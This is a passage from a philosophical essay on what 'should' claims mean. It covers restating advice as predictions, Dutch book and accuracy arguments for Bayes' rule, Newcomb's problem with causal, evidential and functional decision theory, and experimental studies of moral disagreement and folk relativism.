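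Another of Wentworth's examples is a review of the PlayStation 5, written during the Covid pandemic. The reviewer described mass unemployment, a cruel health system and the threat of political violence, and concluded that many people wouldn't be able to buy the console. The journalist Matt Yglesias criticised this as a bad forecast, since American households were saving far more than usual, and the console did sell out. Wentworth goes through the reviewer's reasons and finds that only unemployment would make much difference to sales. This is a good exercise, though a little unfair to the reviewer, because a console can sell out even if many people are too poor to buy it.

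Wentworth warns that removing the moral belief from a prediction doesn't automatically improve it. Suppose people in a fishing village think it sinful to eat shellfish in summer. A visitor who concludes that summer shellfish must be safe, because sin can't make anyone ill, may become very ill. The villagers' rule could have survived because it prevents poisoning, even if none of them could explain it that way.

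Wentworth got most of the benefit from trying the exercise for a single week, and he doesn't do it all the time. Some staff at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, have also used it. One reports that a colleague, Jacob Lagerros, would ask people to taboo "should" whenever they made a vague claim about what the team should do. This was "pretty annoying", but it helped in a way Wentworth hadn't stressed. A speaker may know why the team should do something while the listener has no idea, and someone who doesn't know the purpose of a task can easily do it badly. For about a week, the team's chat program replied to every "should" with "what do you mean by should?" These reports come from people who already liked the idea, so they are weak evidence that it would help anyone else.

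### Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule

"One should update one's beliefs by Bayes' rule" doesn't sound like advice that depends on anyone's goals. The rule applies when an agent learns some evidence E and nothing more. The agent's new probability for any claim H is then its old probability for H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H | E) = old P(H and E) / old P(E)

Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. An agent can break it, whereas Bayes' theorem is a mathematical truth that holds whatever anyone does.

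Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?*, distinguishes three things that Bayes' rule might govern: how you actually change your beliefs, the plan you would endorse for every piece of evidence you might receive, and what you are disposed to do. These can differ. A doctor might endorse a plan to revise her diagnosis if a test comes back negative, be disposed to ignore negative results when she is tired, and never receive one. So the name "Bayes' rule" is not enough to identify the procedure D. The example below is about an agent's plan and assumes that the agent will carry it out.

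Let E be that it rains tonight, and H that a certain horse wins tomorrow. The agent gives E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.8 given E. By Bayes' rule, if it learns that it has rained, it should believe H to 0.8. But it plans to believe H only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this offers it three transactions:

1. This evening, the agent pays $0.80 for a ticket that is worth $1 if the horse wins. If it doesn't rain, the bookmaker cancels the ticket and returns the money.
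2. Also this evening, the agent bets $0.10 at even odds that it will rain.
3. If it rains, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $0.60. The agent now believes H to 0.6, so it considers this a fair price and sells.

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the horse | −$0.80 + $0.60 = −$0.20 | $0 |
| Bet on rain | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The agent considers each transaction fair at the time, yet loses ten cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar set of three wagers that costs the agent two cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* attributes the general argument for Bayes' rule to David Lewis.

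An agent that planned to follow the rule would sell the ticket back for $0.80. It would then gain $0.10 if it rained and lose $0.10 if it didn't. The restatement is as follows:

- Suppose an agent has these beliefs, accepts every transaction it considers fair, and meets a bookmaker who offers these three. If it plans to believe H to 0.6 on learning E, it will lose $0.10 whether or not E occurs. If it plans to believe H to 0.8, it will end up with the same amount if E doesn't occur, and with $0.20 more if E does.
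- By the standard of having more money, the second plan ranks above the first.

This is true, but it is much narrower than "one should update one's beliefs by Bayes' rule". The agent may never meet such a bookmaker, and it can refuse to bet if it does. Ten cents is also a small loss, and Frank Ramsey, who first suggested arguments of this kind, noticed that people may not want to bother with trifles. The bookmaker could also take the other side of each transaction. The agent would then sell the ticket for $0.80, buy it back for $0.60 if it rained, and bet $0.10 against rain, so it would gain ten cents whatever happened. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would lose ten cents to this bookmaker if it rained.

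The restatement also doesn't imply that 0.8 was a sensible number. If the agent chose it because of a dream, the beliefs it reaches by Bayes' rule will depend on that dream. The example also allows the agent to learn only one of two things, that it rained or that it didn't, which can't both be true. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems behind diachronic Dutch book arguments rely on substantial assumptions about which evidence an agent might receive. He concludes that the arguments are invalid.

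Defenders of Dutch book arguments often reply that the money only illustrates a defect in the agent, which approves every part of a package that can only lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best version of this reply does reveal a defect in how an agent evaluates bets, at least for beliefs held at a single time, but only if the agent's beliefs guide its choices in a particular way. A defender who then calls the agent irrational is using a normative word again. The word could mean that the agent approves a package that loses money however things turn out, which is a description, or it could mean that the agent ought to change, which the bets alone don't establish.

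The same rule can also serve a standard that has nothing to do with money. Suppose we measure the error of a belief by squaring its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the horse wins and 0 if it loses. By the agent's own present beliefs, the horse will win with probability 0.8 if it rains, so the expected error of planning to believe H to x is:

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x²

This is 0.20 for a planned belief of 0.6 and 0.16 for a planned belief of 0.8, which is the lowest possible value. The argument doesn't need a bookmaker, but it still depends on the agent trusting its own 0.8. Philosophers have looked for stronger results about accuracy. In *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, Nielsen (2021) found a counterexample to part of a theorem that Briggs and Pettigrew had used to defend the rule. This showed that their argument was unsound, and he then looked for a sound version.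 People can find mistakes like this when a claim is specific about which procedure has which result, but "Bayesians are more rational" is too vague to have a counterexample.

### Choosing which consequences to mention

In 2010, New York chose at random which homeless applicants could join a programme called Homebase, and followed those it turned away as a control group. The programme was already helping as many people as it could. Scott Stringer, the Manhattan borough president, said the city should stop the experiment at once and shouldn't be "making guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable". Wentworth restates this as "immediately stopping this experiment would ____ for the homeless", and he thinks nothing can fill the blank, because stopping would not help any homeless person.

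Wentworth may be right about the benefits. But Stringer didn't say "for the homeless", and he may not have been talking about benefits. Another consequence of stopping the experiment is that the city would no longer use vulnerable people as research subjects. Someone who thinks this matters in itself can complete the sentence without getting any facts wrong. Wentworth's blank can only be filled with a benefit to the homeless, so he supplied a standard when he wrote it.

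This is a serious objection to the practice, because nobody can list all the consequences of an action, and anyone who restates a claim has to choose which to mention. Anna mentioned 30 cases of malaria. She could have mentioned that Carla was going to Greece to see her sister. The selection can be one-sided even if every prediction in the restatement is true. The wording can also favour one side. Wentworth praises an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander for explaining the conflict between jihad and the war on terror without judging it. The essay describes them as a single parasite that moves between two hosts, but few people would want their cause described as a parasite. "Each side's attacks make the other side more likely to attack" gives the same explanation more neutrally.

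A defender can reply that the template isn't meant to remove values. Anna has to state her standard in the second part, and Carla can then ask how her sister's company ranks by that standard, or add the visit to the list. If Anna had only said "should", Carla would have had to guess what Anna had left out. This is a good reply when both people know the facts. When only the speaker does, as with a salesman and his customer, the listener can't add a consequence she has never heard of, and a list of accurate predictions may make her less suspicious than she ought to be.

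### Urging, advising and pressing

People also use "should" to get each other to act. Muehlhauser recognises that some people say "stealing is wrong" to express disgust or to tell others not to steal, and he sets these uses aside to discuss people who are asserting facts. But many speakers assert a fact and urge action at the same time. Anna was trying to get Carla to give money to charity when she told her that she should. Once the claim is restated, Carla can agree with both parts and still book her flight to Greece, and Anna has said nothing against it. *What is/are the definition(s) of "Should"?*, on LessWrong, similarly notes that if Bob tells Alice only what she should do by his standard, she can reply that this is interesting but she doesn't care.

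Anna can put the urging back by adding "please do it" or "I'd be disappointed if you didn't". This makes it clear who wants Carla to give. But it is weaker than "should", because Carla can turn down a friend's request without being wrong about anything, and Anna may have thought that Carla would be wrong not to give.

A prediction is often enough by itself. The same contributor observes that we usually tell people things because we want them to act, as when we warn someone about a deadly snake nearby. He imagines Bob choosing whichever proposition would lead Alice to act if she believed it. The warning works because Alice already wants to avoid being bitten. If she didn't care, Bob would have to find another fact that would move her to act, and he would then be choosing facts for their effect on her, like the salesman.

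In *Bids To Defer On Value Judgements* (2023), Wentworth compares "broccoli is good for you" with "broccoli decreases cholesterol". The second sentence leads him to ask how large the effect is, where the information came from, and whether he wants lower cholesterol more than tastier food. The first encourages him to accept someone else's verdict without asking these questions. He thinks such verdicts can spread whether or not they are true. For example, Alice hears that broccoli is good for people, so she tells Bob, hoping to help, and Bob tells someone else. The verdict may even spread more easily for foods that taste worse than ice cream, because people who eat them seem to have a good reason.

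A commenter replied that the two sentences differ in content, because "good for you" covers many effects and adds that the good ones outweigh the bad, while the sentence about cholesterol mentions only one effect. That seems right, and the weighing is often what people want from advice. A patient who asks her surgeon "Should I have the operation?" may already know the probabilities of success, infection and lasting pain, and still not know how to decide. The surgeon can keep to predictions and still help her by saying, "Most of my patients who cared above all about walking again were glad afterwards that they'd had it." He is then using the patient's own later judgement as the standard, and giving her some evidence about how she would rank the outcomes.

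A "should" claim can also press someone to care about something. On Finlay's account, Viktor pressures Anna by leaving his goal unstated, as if she shared it. If he restates his claim as "if you have children, I will have grandchildren", the pressure mostly disappears, and she may be relieved. But people also press others for better reasons. Suppose a father tells his three-year-old that children who hit end up with nobody to play with. This is a fair prediction and gives the boy a reason to stop, but it doesn't press him to care that he hurt someone, which the father also wanted.

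## Can restatement settle which decision procedure to follow?

When Anna restated her advice about charity, she had to find out which goal she had in mind. But people can want the same thing, agree on all the facts, and still recommend different actions. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

You face a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the closed box or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied you. He put the million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes. You want as much money as possible and care about nothing else. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

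### Two true conditionals

Suppose 100 people take only the closed box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets nothing | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

If we compare the rows, taking one box looks much better. If we compare people in the same column, whose closed boxes held the same amount, those who took both got $1,000 more. So "you should take one box" and "you should take both" each have a restatement:

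- If a person takes only the closed box, she will probably leave with $1,000,000, and if she takes both, she will probably leave with $1,000.
- Whatever the closed box contains, a person who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than the closed box alone would give her.

Both conditionals are true, and both sides can accept them. *Riches and Rationality*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, is partly a conversation between Erica, who has taken one box, and Chloe, who thinks Erica should have taken both. Chloe points out that Erica would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she made the right choice.

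They disagree about which conditional a decision should rest on. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. Let p be the probability that the closed box is full. Your choice can't affect p now, so taking only the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better whatever p is. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that you had done them. Learning that you had taken only the closed box would be excellent news, because the box would almost certainly be full.

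Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which ranks the possible outputs of your decision procedure. They compare you and the predictor to two calculators. If both work properly, they show the same answer for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with a good model of how you decide will already have worked out the answer you are about to reach. If your procedure returns "one box", the closed box is probably full.

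This gives the same figures as evidential decision theory, $990,000 and $11,000, but the two theories differ elsewhere. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Under evidential decision theory, a person who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should smoke. The lesion contains no model of how she decides, so whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on what her decision procedure returns. They admit that the example is contrived.

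### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

Suppose Anna takes one box and Carla takes both. Anna will very probably leave with a million and Carla with a thousand, and Anna may ask why Carla isn't rich if she is so clever. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies for people like Carla. He argues that Carla's closed box was empty before she reached the table, so she never had a choice about having a million. She took all the money there was, while Anna left $1,000 behind. Lewis says the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who draw the same moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people handsomely for being irrational, irrational people will get rich.

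*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a case in which you receive a reward each time you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You would profit from being bad at logic, even though the arguments would still be fallacious.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that for any decision theory, someone could construct a problem that makes it lose. For example, a predictor might reward only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They consider this unfair because the reward depends on how people decide. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box for anyone who predictably takes only one, whatever the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival, although they haven't managed to define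 fairness precisely.

This is a good answer to anyone who says the predictor discriminates against a theory, but Carla needn't say that. She can agree that he withholds the million from people who are going to take both boxes, and still deny that she could have gained anything by not taking the clear box. Gallow's Chloe similarly complains that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. Erica thinks wealth is evidence of rationality when someone repeatedly faces the same choice and always chooses the same way. In such a series, a one-boxer keeps finding full boxes. Chloe can call this a run of good opportunities, so repeating the game doesn't settle the argument.

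Lewis concluded, with regret, that the two sides can't even agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. A predictor might announce that he will leave a million for people who do whatever evidential decision theory counts as irrational. But once people believe him, doing that thing is very good news for them, so evidential decision theory counts it as rational, and the announcement contradicts itself. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that anyone could reward irrationality in this way, except by surprise, so Lewis called the result a standoff.

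### What would have happened?

Carla says, "If I had taken one box, I would have got nothing." Anna replies, "If you had taken one box, he would have predicted it, and you would have got a million." Carla holds the contents of the box fixed and Anna holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, so their claims only sound contradictory.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person making a decision should ask what would happen if she took each option. They read "would" as Carla does, but English also allows Anna's reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* repeats an example about a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep and got up today at eight. If he says, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten", we understand him, though getting up at six wouldn't have caused him to go to bed at ten. But the same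 paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need, so showing that Anna's sentence is good English doesn't show that she should decide by it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger complaint that imagining a different choice with the same prediction is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. Two-boxers often argue that taking both boxes "dominates" taking one, meaning it is better whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, so this argument only restates causal decision theory. They prefer to compare theories by how much utility agents get from following them, but that comparison isn't neutral either, since Carla rejects it for the reasons Lewis gave.

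### How the predictor does it

A restatement has to include the circumstances, and the usual story leaves out how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, believes this is why 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. He points out that the predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect. If he is right with probability R, one-boxers are richer on average when

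R × 1,000,000 > R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000

which is true when R is greater than 0.5005. Someone could probably do better than that with no more than statistics about the participants. Suppose the predictor goes mainly by people's ages, because he has found that older people more often take both boxes. Carla is the age she is, and leaving $1,000 on the table won't make her younger. Neal hopes everyone will agree that the right choice in realistic cases like this is to take both.

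He thinks near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate each participant's thoughts. If a simulation of Carla would be conscious, she can't tell whether she is the real Carla or the simulated one. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and wants the real Carla to have the money. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If she is real, that choice costs her $1,000. On average, choosing one box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even by causal decision theory she should take one box.

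Describing the predictor more fully therefore resolves some of the dispute. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all give the same advice about the simulation. If the predictor goes by age, a functional decision theorist may well side with Neal, because a record of someone's birthday is much more like the lesion than like a second calculator. But many methods of prediction fall between statistics and simulation. A friend who knows Carla well might predict her choice by imagining how she would argue with herself. Neal would still advise her to take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably advise her to take one.

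### Three ways to follow a procedure

Many of the sailors who meant to give to charity every month soon lapsed. In Newcomb's problem, even someone who never lapses can follow "take one box" in three senses, with different results:

- She does one act. At the table, she leaves the clear box behind. She gets $1,000 less than if she had taken both.
- She adopts a policy. Before the predictor studies her, she resolves to take one box, and she always keeps her resolutions. On average she gets $990,000 instead of $11,000.
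- Someone builds her that way. Mei, who wrote the chess program, writes another program to play Newcomb's game for her, and the predictor reads the code. If the code makes the program take one box, Mei gets $990,000 on average.

A causal decision theorist can accept all three claims. A resolution made early enough helps cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would bind herself in advance to take one box, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. A person can think that causal decision theory is right about what to do at the table and still not want to build a machine that follows it. Many arguments about Newcomb's problem would end if each side said which sense of "should" it meant. The remaining dispute is about someone already at the table who never bound herself to anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should do what she would have bound herself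 to do.

An agent's policy also differs from its design. Two programs can make the same choice in every situation but reach it by different calculations. If a mind reader pays a million to any agent that uses evidential decision theory, one of these programs may get the money and the other nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of problem unfair.

Judging acts and judging policies conflict most sharply when the agent already knows what the predictor has done. Suppose both boxes are clear and Carla can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares still think she should take only that box, because people who would take both on seeing a million almost never see one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, says it is rational to take both, since that guarantees her $1,000 more. It traces the disagreement to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it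 is good for the agent. Two-boxers accept that taking one box is the more profitable pattern, but they don't think this makes it the right choice for someone who can already see the money.

A case in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* has a worse outcome. You have to choose between two boxes, Left and Right, and Left would save you a little effort. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in Left if he expected you to choose Right. You can see the bomb, and you will never meet another predictor. Functional decision theory nevertheless recommends Left. The restatements again seem to conflict:

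- Of people whose policy is to take Left, all but one in a trillion trillion find no bomb there and save themselves some effort.
- A person who can see the bomb and takes Left burns to death.

Both are true. The first is a reason to commit to Left, if you can, before the prediction is made, and the post's title proposes reading the theory as about commitment. A causal decision theorist would have little objection to the theory on that reading. But Yudkowsky and Soares also mean it to guide someone who is already looking at the boxes, and "take the bomb" is a terrible answer if she asks what to do now.

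Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example. A blackmailer demands $1,000 from Fiona, who follows functional decision theory and will lose $1,000,000 if she refuses. The blackmailer only approaches people he expects to pay, but suppose he wrongly approaches 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, because blackmailers always approach people who pay. So Fiona refuses, even after she receives the letter. If he made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, she would pay. Many people admire someone who won't give in to blackmail, but few would admire someone who used the same reasoning to reach for the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some of their conclusions are odd, but reply that an agent who reasons like this will usually end up better off, which is the first conditional again.

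### "Could", "would" and "should"

Mei's program shows why nobody can define "should" for these cases without also defining "could" and "would". Like her chess program, it compares the moves it could make by what would happen after each, and the best of these is the one it "should" make. But Mei's code and the program's input allow only one move. To estimate what would happen if it made another, the program has to represent something that won't happen, and Mei has to decide what else to change in that representation. She has at least three options:

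- Change only the move. The predictor's reading of the code stays the same, so the program takes both boxes.
- Change the code that produces the move. The predictor would then have read different code, so the program takes one box.
- Change the result of the calculation wherever anyone or anything carries it out, including in the predictor's model. The program again takes one box.

The second and third options lead to different choices when the program plays against a copy of itself. In a game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, two identical players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under the second option, changing the code in one machine wouldn't change the code in the other, so the program defects. Under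 the third, a different result in one machine means a different result in the other, so the program cooperates.

Anna and Carla also disagree partly about "could". Anna thinks Carla could have had a million, while Carla thinks she could only have had what was in the boxes.

This is a gap in the method of restatement. Anna checked her claim about charity for leftover normative words such as "effective", but "would" doesn't look normative, so it would have passed. That does no harm for mosquito nets, because nobody decides how many nets to hang by predicting whether Carla will pay for them. But when other people act on predictions of what the agent will do, a restatement also has to specify what is held fixed. We can write an accurate restatement for each reading of "would", but that doesn't show which reading to act on.

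### When a standard ranks another procedure higher

A standard for judging actions can also differ from a procedure for choosing them. Suppose Anna is on watch at night and wants to avoid collisions. Whenever another ship approaches head-on, she turns to starboard, as the rules of navigation require. Suppose this is the safer turn in 990 of 1,000 such meetings. If she worked out the safer turn afresh each time, she would get it right only 950 times, because she would be tired and in a hurry. Judged by the standard of avoiding collisions, she turns the wrong way ten times when she follows the rule, but she still does better by that standard than if she tried to apply it directly.

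Eugene Bales made this distinction in a 1971 paper on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good. Utilitarianism can correctly describe what makes actions right even if people who try to calculate the good they will do usually do less of it. Peter Railton extended the point to character in 1984. In his example, a man makes an extra trip to see his wife, although giving the fare to charity would have done more good. The trip may be wrong by the utilitarian standard. But if he would do less good over his life as a man who couldn't put his wife first, it is better by the same standard for him to be someone who makes such trips.

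Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats have no effect on him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

A causal decision theorist can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way. By the causal standard, becoming a one-boxer is better than remaining a two-boxer before the prediction, and taking both boxes is better than taking one at the table. These rankings don't contradict each other, because they compare different things at different times. But Anna needs her rule because she makes mistakes in a hurry, whereas a causal agent who never made a mistake would still want to be a one-boxer before the prediction.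 Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the causal theory, because they want one rule that a person can both endorse beforehand and use at the table. Parfit's example suggests that a correct standard needn't provide such a rule, though someone asking for a procedure can still reasonably prefer one that meets both conditions.

### Winning by definition

A contributor to *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, on LessWrong, thought that "if you want to accomplish X, then you ought to do Y" could in principle become a mathematical statement, assuming there is a right decision theory. People dispute that assumption in debates over Newcomb's problem.

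Dai (2013), in *Normativity and Meta-Philosophy*, uses "You should one-box in Newcomb's problem" as an example of a sentence that a theory of "should" has to explain. When a reader suggested giving up "should" for good because it has so many meanings, Dai replied that replacing a word is risky for anyone who doesn't yet fully understand what they mean by it. If we replace "should" with causal decision theory's formula for expected utility, the sentence about one-boxing is false, and the conversation ends before anyone can work out a rival theory, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a predecessor of functional decision theory. Substituting the functional formula would be just as unfair to Lewis. Either side could win the argument by definition, but the other would still want to know whether to take one box or both.

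Another commenter objected that not knowing what you mean by a word is a poor reason to go on using it. The objection is fair, and Anna and Carla can partly meet it by stating both conditionals and keeping "should" only for the choice between them. Dai noticed that the word is hard to avoid there. When someone says that we should write "this action increases utility" as one formula and not another, that "should" can't simply mean what the formula means. One reader suggested choosing the formula that leads to the most utility when people use it, but Anna and Carla can disagree about which formula that is. If the predictor has already left, Carla thinks that switching formulas would cost her $1,000, while Anna thinks it would very probably make Carla a millionaire.

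## Do people who use different standards still disagree?

Viktor says, "Anna should have a child." Carla answers, "No, she shouldn't." Suppose they agree about every fact of Anna's life, but Viktor's standard is carrying on the family, while Carla's is friendship and work at sea. If each claim is about the speaker's own standard, both can be true, and Viktor could accept Carla's claim while still hoping for a grandchild.

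Yet the original exchange seemed to be an argument in which they couldn't both be right. Many philosophers think this refutes every theory on which the standard varies with the speaker or the speaker's group. Finlay (2017), in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, calls it the problem of lost disagreement. When he polled the audience at a metaethics workshop, he estimated that fewer than one in twenty had any sympathy for such theories. The argument against them has three premises and a conclusion:

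1. Viktor and Carla disagree.
2. If one speaker makes a moral claim, another denies it, and they thereby disagree, then at least one of their claims must be false.
3. If "should" refers to each speaker's own standard, both claims can be true.
4. So "should" does not refer to each speaker's own standard.

Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, call two claims exclusionary if at least one of them must be false. They reject the second premise, but first they make the best case they can for it. If Gabe says that 3,677 is prime and Amanda says "No, it isn't", they disagree, and one of them must be wrong. If Kara in Australia says "It's raining here" and Tim in Boston says "It's not raining here", they don't disagree, and Tim couldn't sensibly begin with "No". The simplest explanation is that only Gabe's and Amanda's claims are exclusionary. Since Carla can say "No"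 to Viktor, their claims seem to be exclusionary too.

Everyone has to allow some exceptions. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything true or false. If Cody says that John ate some of the cookies and Sally answers "No, he ate all of them", what Cody said is strictly true. But Viktor isn't making a suggestion, at least on the surface, and Carla isn't correcting an understatement, so a contextualist has to explain her "No" some other way.

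### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

In 1952, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands among cannibals and learns which word they use to commend people. The cannibals apply it to bold men who collect a lot of scalps, while the missionary calls people good if they are gentle and collect none. Hare thought that the two sides really disagree about who is good, so the cannibals' word and "good" must mean the same thing. Since the two sides describe a good person differently, he concluded that the shared meaning is the use of the word to commend. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) take this as an example of a common argument in metaethics, which infers from a genuine disagreement that the speakers mean the same thing by their words.

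Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed the best-known version in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid. A visitor from Earth who discovered this would conclude that the word means something else there, and wouldn't argue with them about what water is.

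On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good", "right" and "should" much as we do, to decide how to act and to judge each other. But our use of these words tracks how much good an action does overall, while theirs tracks whether it respects certain duties. Horgan and Timmons suggest that this could be because Twin Earthers feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one. An Earthling might say that she should, and a Twin Earther that she shouldn't. If moral words refer to whatever each planet's usage tracks, both are right, and they should stop arguing, as they would if they found that they were using "water" for two different liquids. Horgan and Timmons expect us to find this absurd, because the two speakers seem to be giving different answers to the same question.

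This case is harder for a contextualist than the quarrel about Anna. Viktor and Carla live in the same society, so a contextualist could say that they share some deeper standard and that one of them has misapplied it. We share no history or code with the Twin Earthers, so appealing to the community's code gives the wrong result, just as appealing to the speaker's standard does. Horgan and Timmons were arguing against naturalists, who hold that moral words refer to properties the sciences could study. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow, 2024) defends analytic naturalism, arguing that disagreements between communities create no special difficulty for it.

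The example depends partly on how similar the Twin Earthers are to us. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters also use their word to decide what to do, yet he thinks they aren't disagreeing with us, and many readers find that plausible. Someone who thinks the Twin Earthers disagree with us but the Pebblesorters don't may think so because Twin Earthers care about promises and injuries, whereas Pebblesorters care about heaps of pebbles. Psychologists can test whether people's judgements about moral disputes depend on how alike the speakers are.

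### What people say when asked

Early experiments seemed to support the second premise. Shaun Nichols (2004) described John, who thinks it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who thinks it isn't. About 78% of participants said that one was right and the other wrong, and the rest said that there is no fact of the matter. Goodwin and Darley (2008) told participants that somebody else had rejected a moral statement they accepted, and 70% answered that the other person was mistaken. When Wainryb and colleagues (2004) described similar disputes to children, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds thought that only one side could be correct.

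Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that these results depended on who was disagreeing. Suppose one person says that January is a winter month and another denies it, and we ask people whether one of the two must be wrong. Anyone who pictured two Americans would say yes. That wouldn't show that people think January is a winter month everywhere, because they might answer differently about an American and an Australian.

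They tested this on 223 students in introductory philosophy courses at Baruch College in New York. The students read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds him unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In every version, one of the student's classmates thinks the act is wrong and another person, who varied by version, thinks it is permissible. Each student read only one version, then rated the statement that at least one of the two must be wrong, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

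| Who thinks the act is permissible | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Sam, an ordinary student at the same college | 5.4 |
| A Mamilon, from an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon | 4.4 |
| A Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to have more equilateral pentagons in the universe | 3.2 |

Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 students in Singapore, in case the New York result only reflected a reluctance among Americans to criticise other cultures. They found a weaker version of the same pattern. The other person's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% in New York. After six studies, they concluded that people have no fixed commitment to a single moral truth, and move towards relativism as they think about ways of life more unlike their own.

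Answers varied widely within each New York group. The standard deviation was more than two points on a seven-point scale, so a mean of 4.4 for the Mamilon doesn't show that most students were undecided. The Pentar results are also hard to interpret. Students heard that Pentars have no interest in friendship or love, and some may have doubted that such a being means what we mean by "morally permissible". A student who had this doubt could say both speakers were correct and still believe there is only one moral standard.

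Participants in these experiments judged whether someone must be wrong, but not whether the speakers disagree. Khoo and Knobe tested the two questions separately with 248 people recruited online (mean age 28, 74% men). In their story, Sam tells a classmate that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions, Sam and his classmate are extraterrestrials or members of an Amazonian tribe. Some participants judged whether at least one of the two opinions must be incorrect, and others judged whether Jim was disagreeing with Sam.

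Across a series of experiments, Khoo and Knobe found that when speakers came from very different cultures, people tended to say that the speakers disagreed, but not that one of them had to be incorrect. They conclude that philosophers have had the problem backwards, and that a theory is in trouble if it implies that at least one side must be incorrect in every moral disagreement. Each participant in the first experiment answered only one of the questions, so the result compares group averages and doesn't show that any one person held both opinions.

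Later work supports the idea that such judgements shift with the circumstances. In one set of experiments, people treated ethical claims as less objective after a reminder that society disagrees about them, and as more objective when they read a description or saw a photograph of the person they disagreed with. *It's common sense* (Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, 2023) argues that ordinary people don't think disagreeing requires conflicting beliefs. The studies are hard to compare because researchers have used "realism", "absolutism" and "objectivism" for the same position (Moss et al., 2025).

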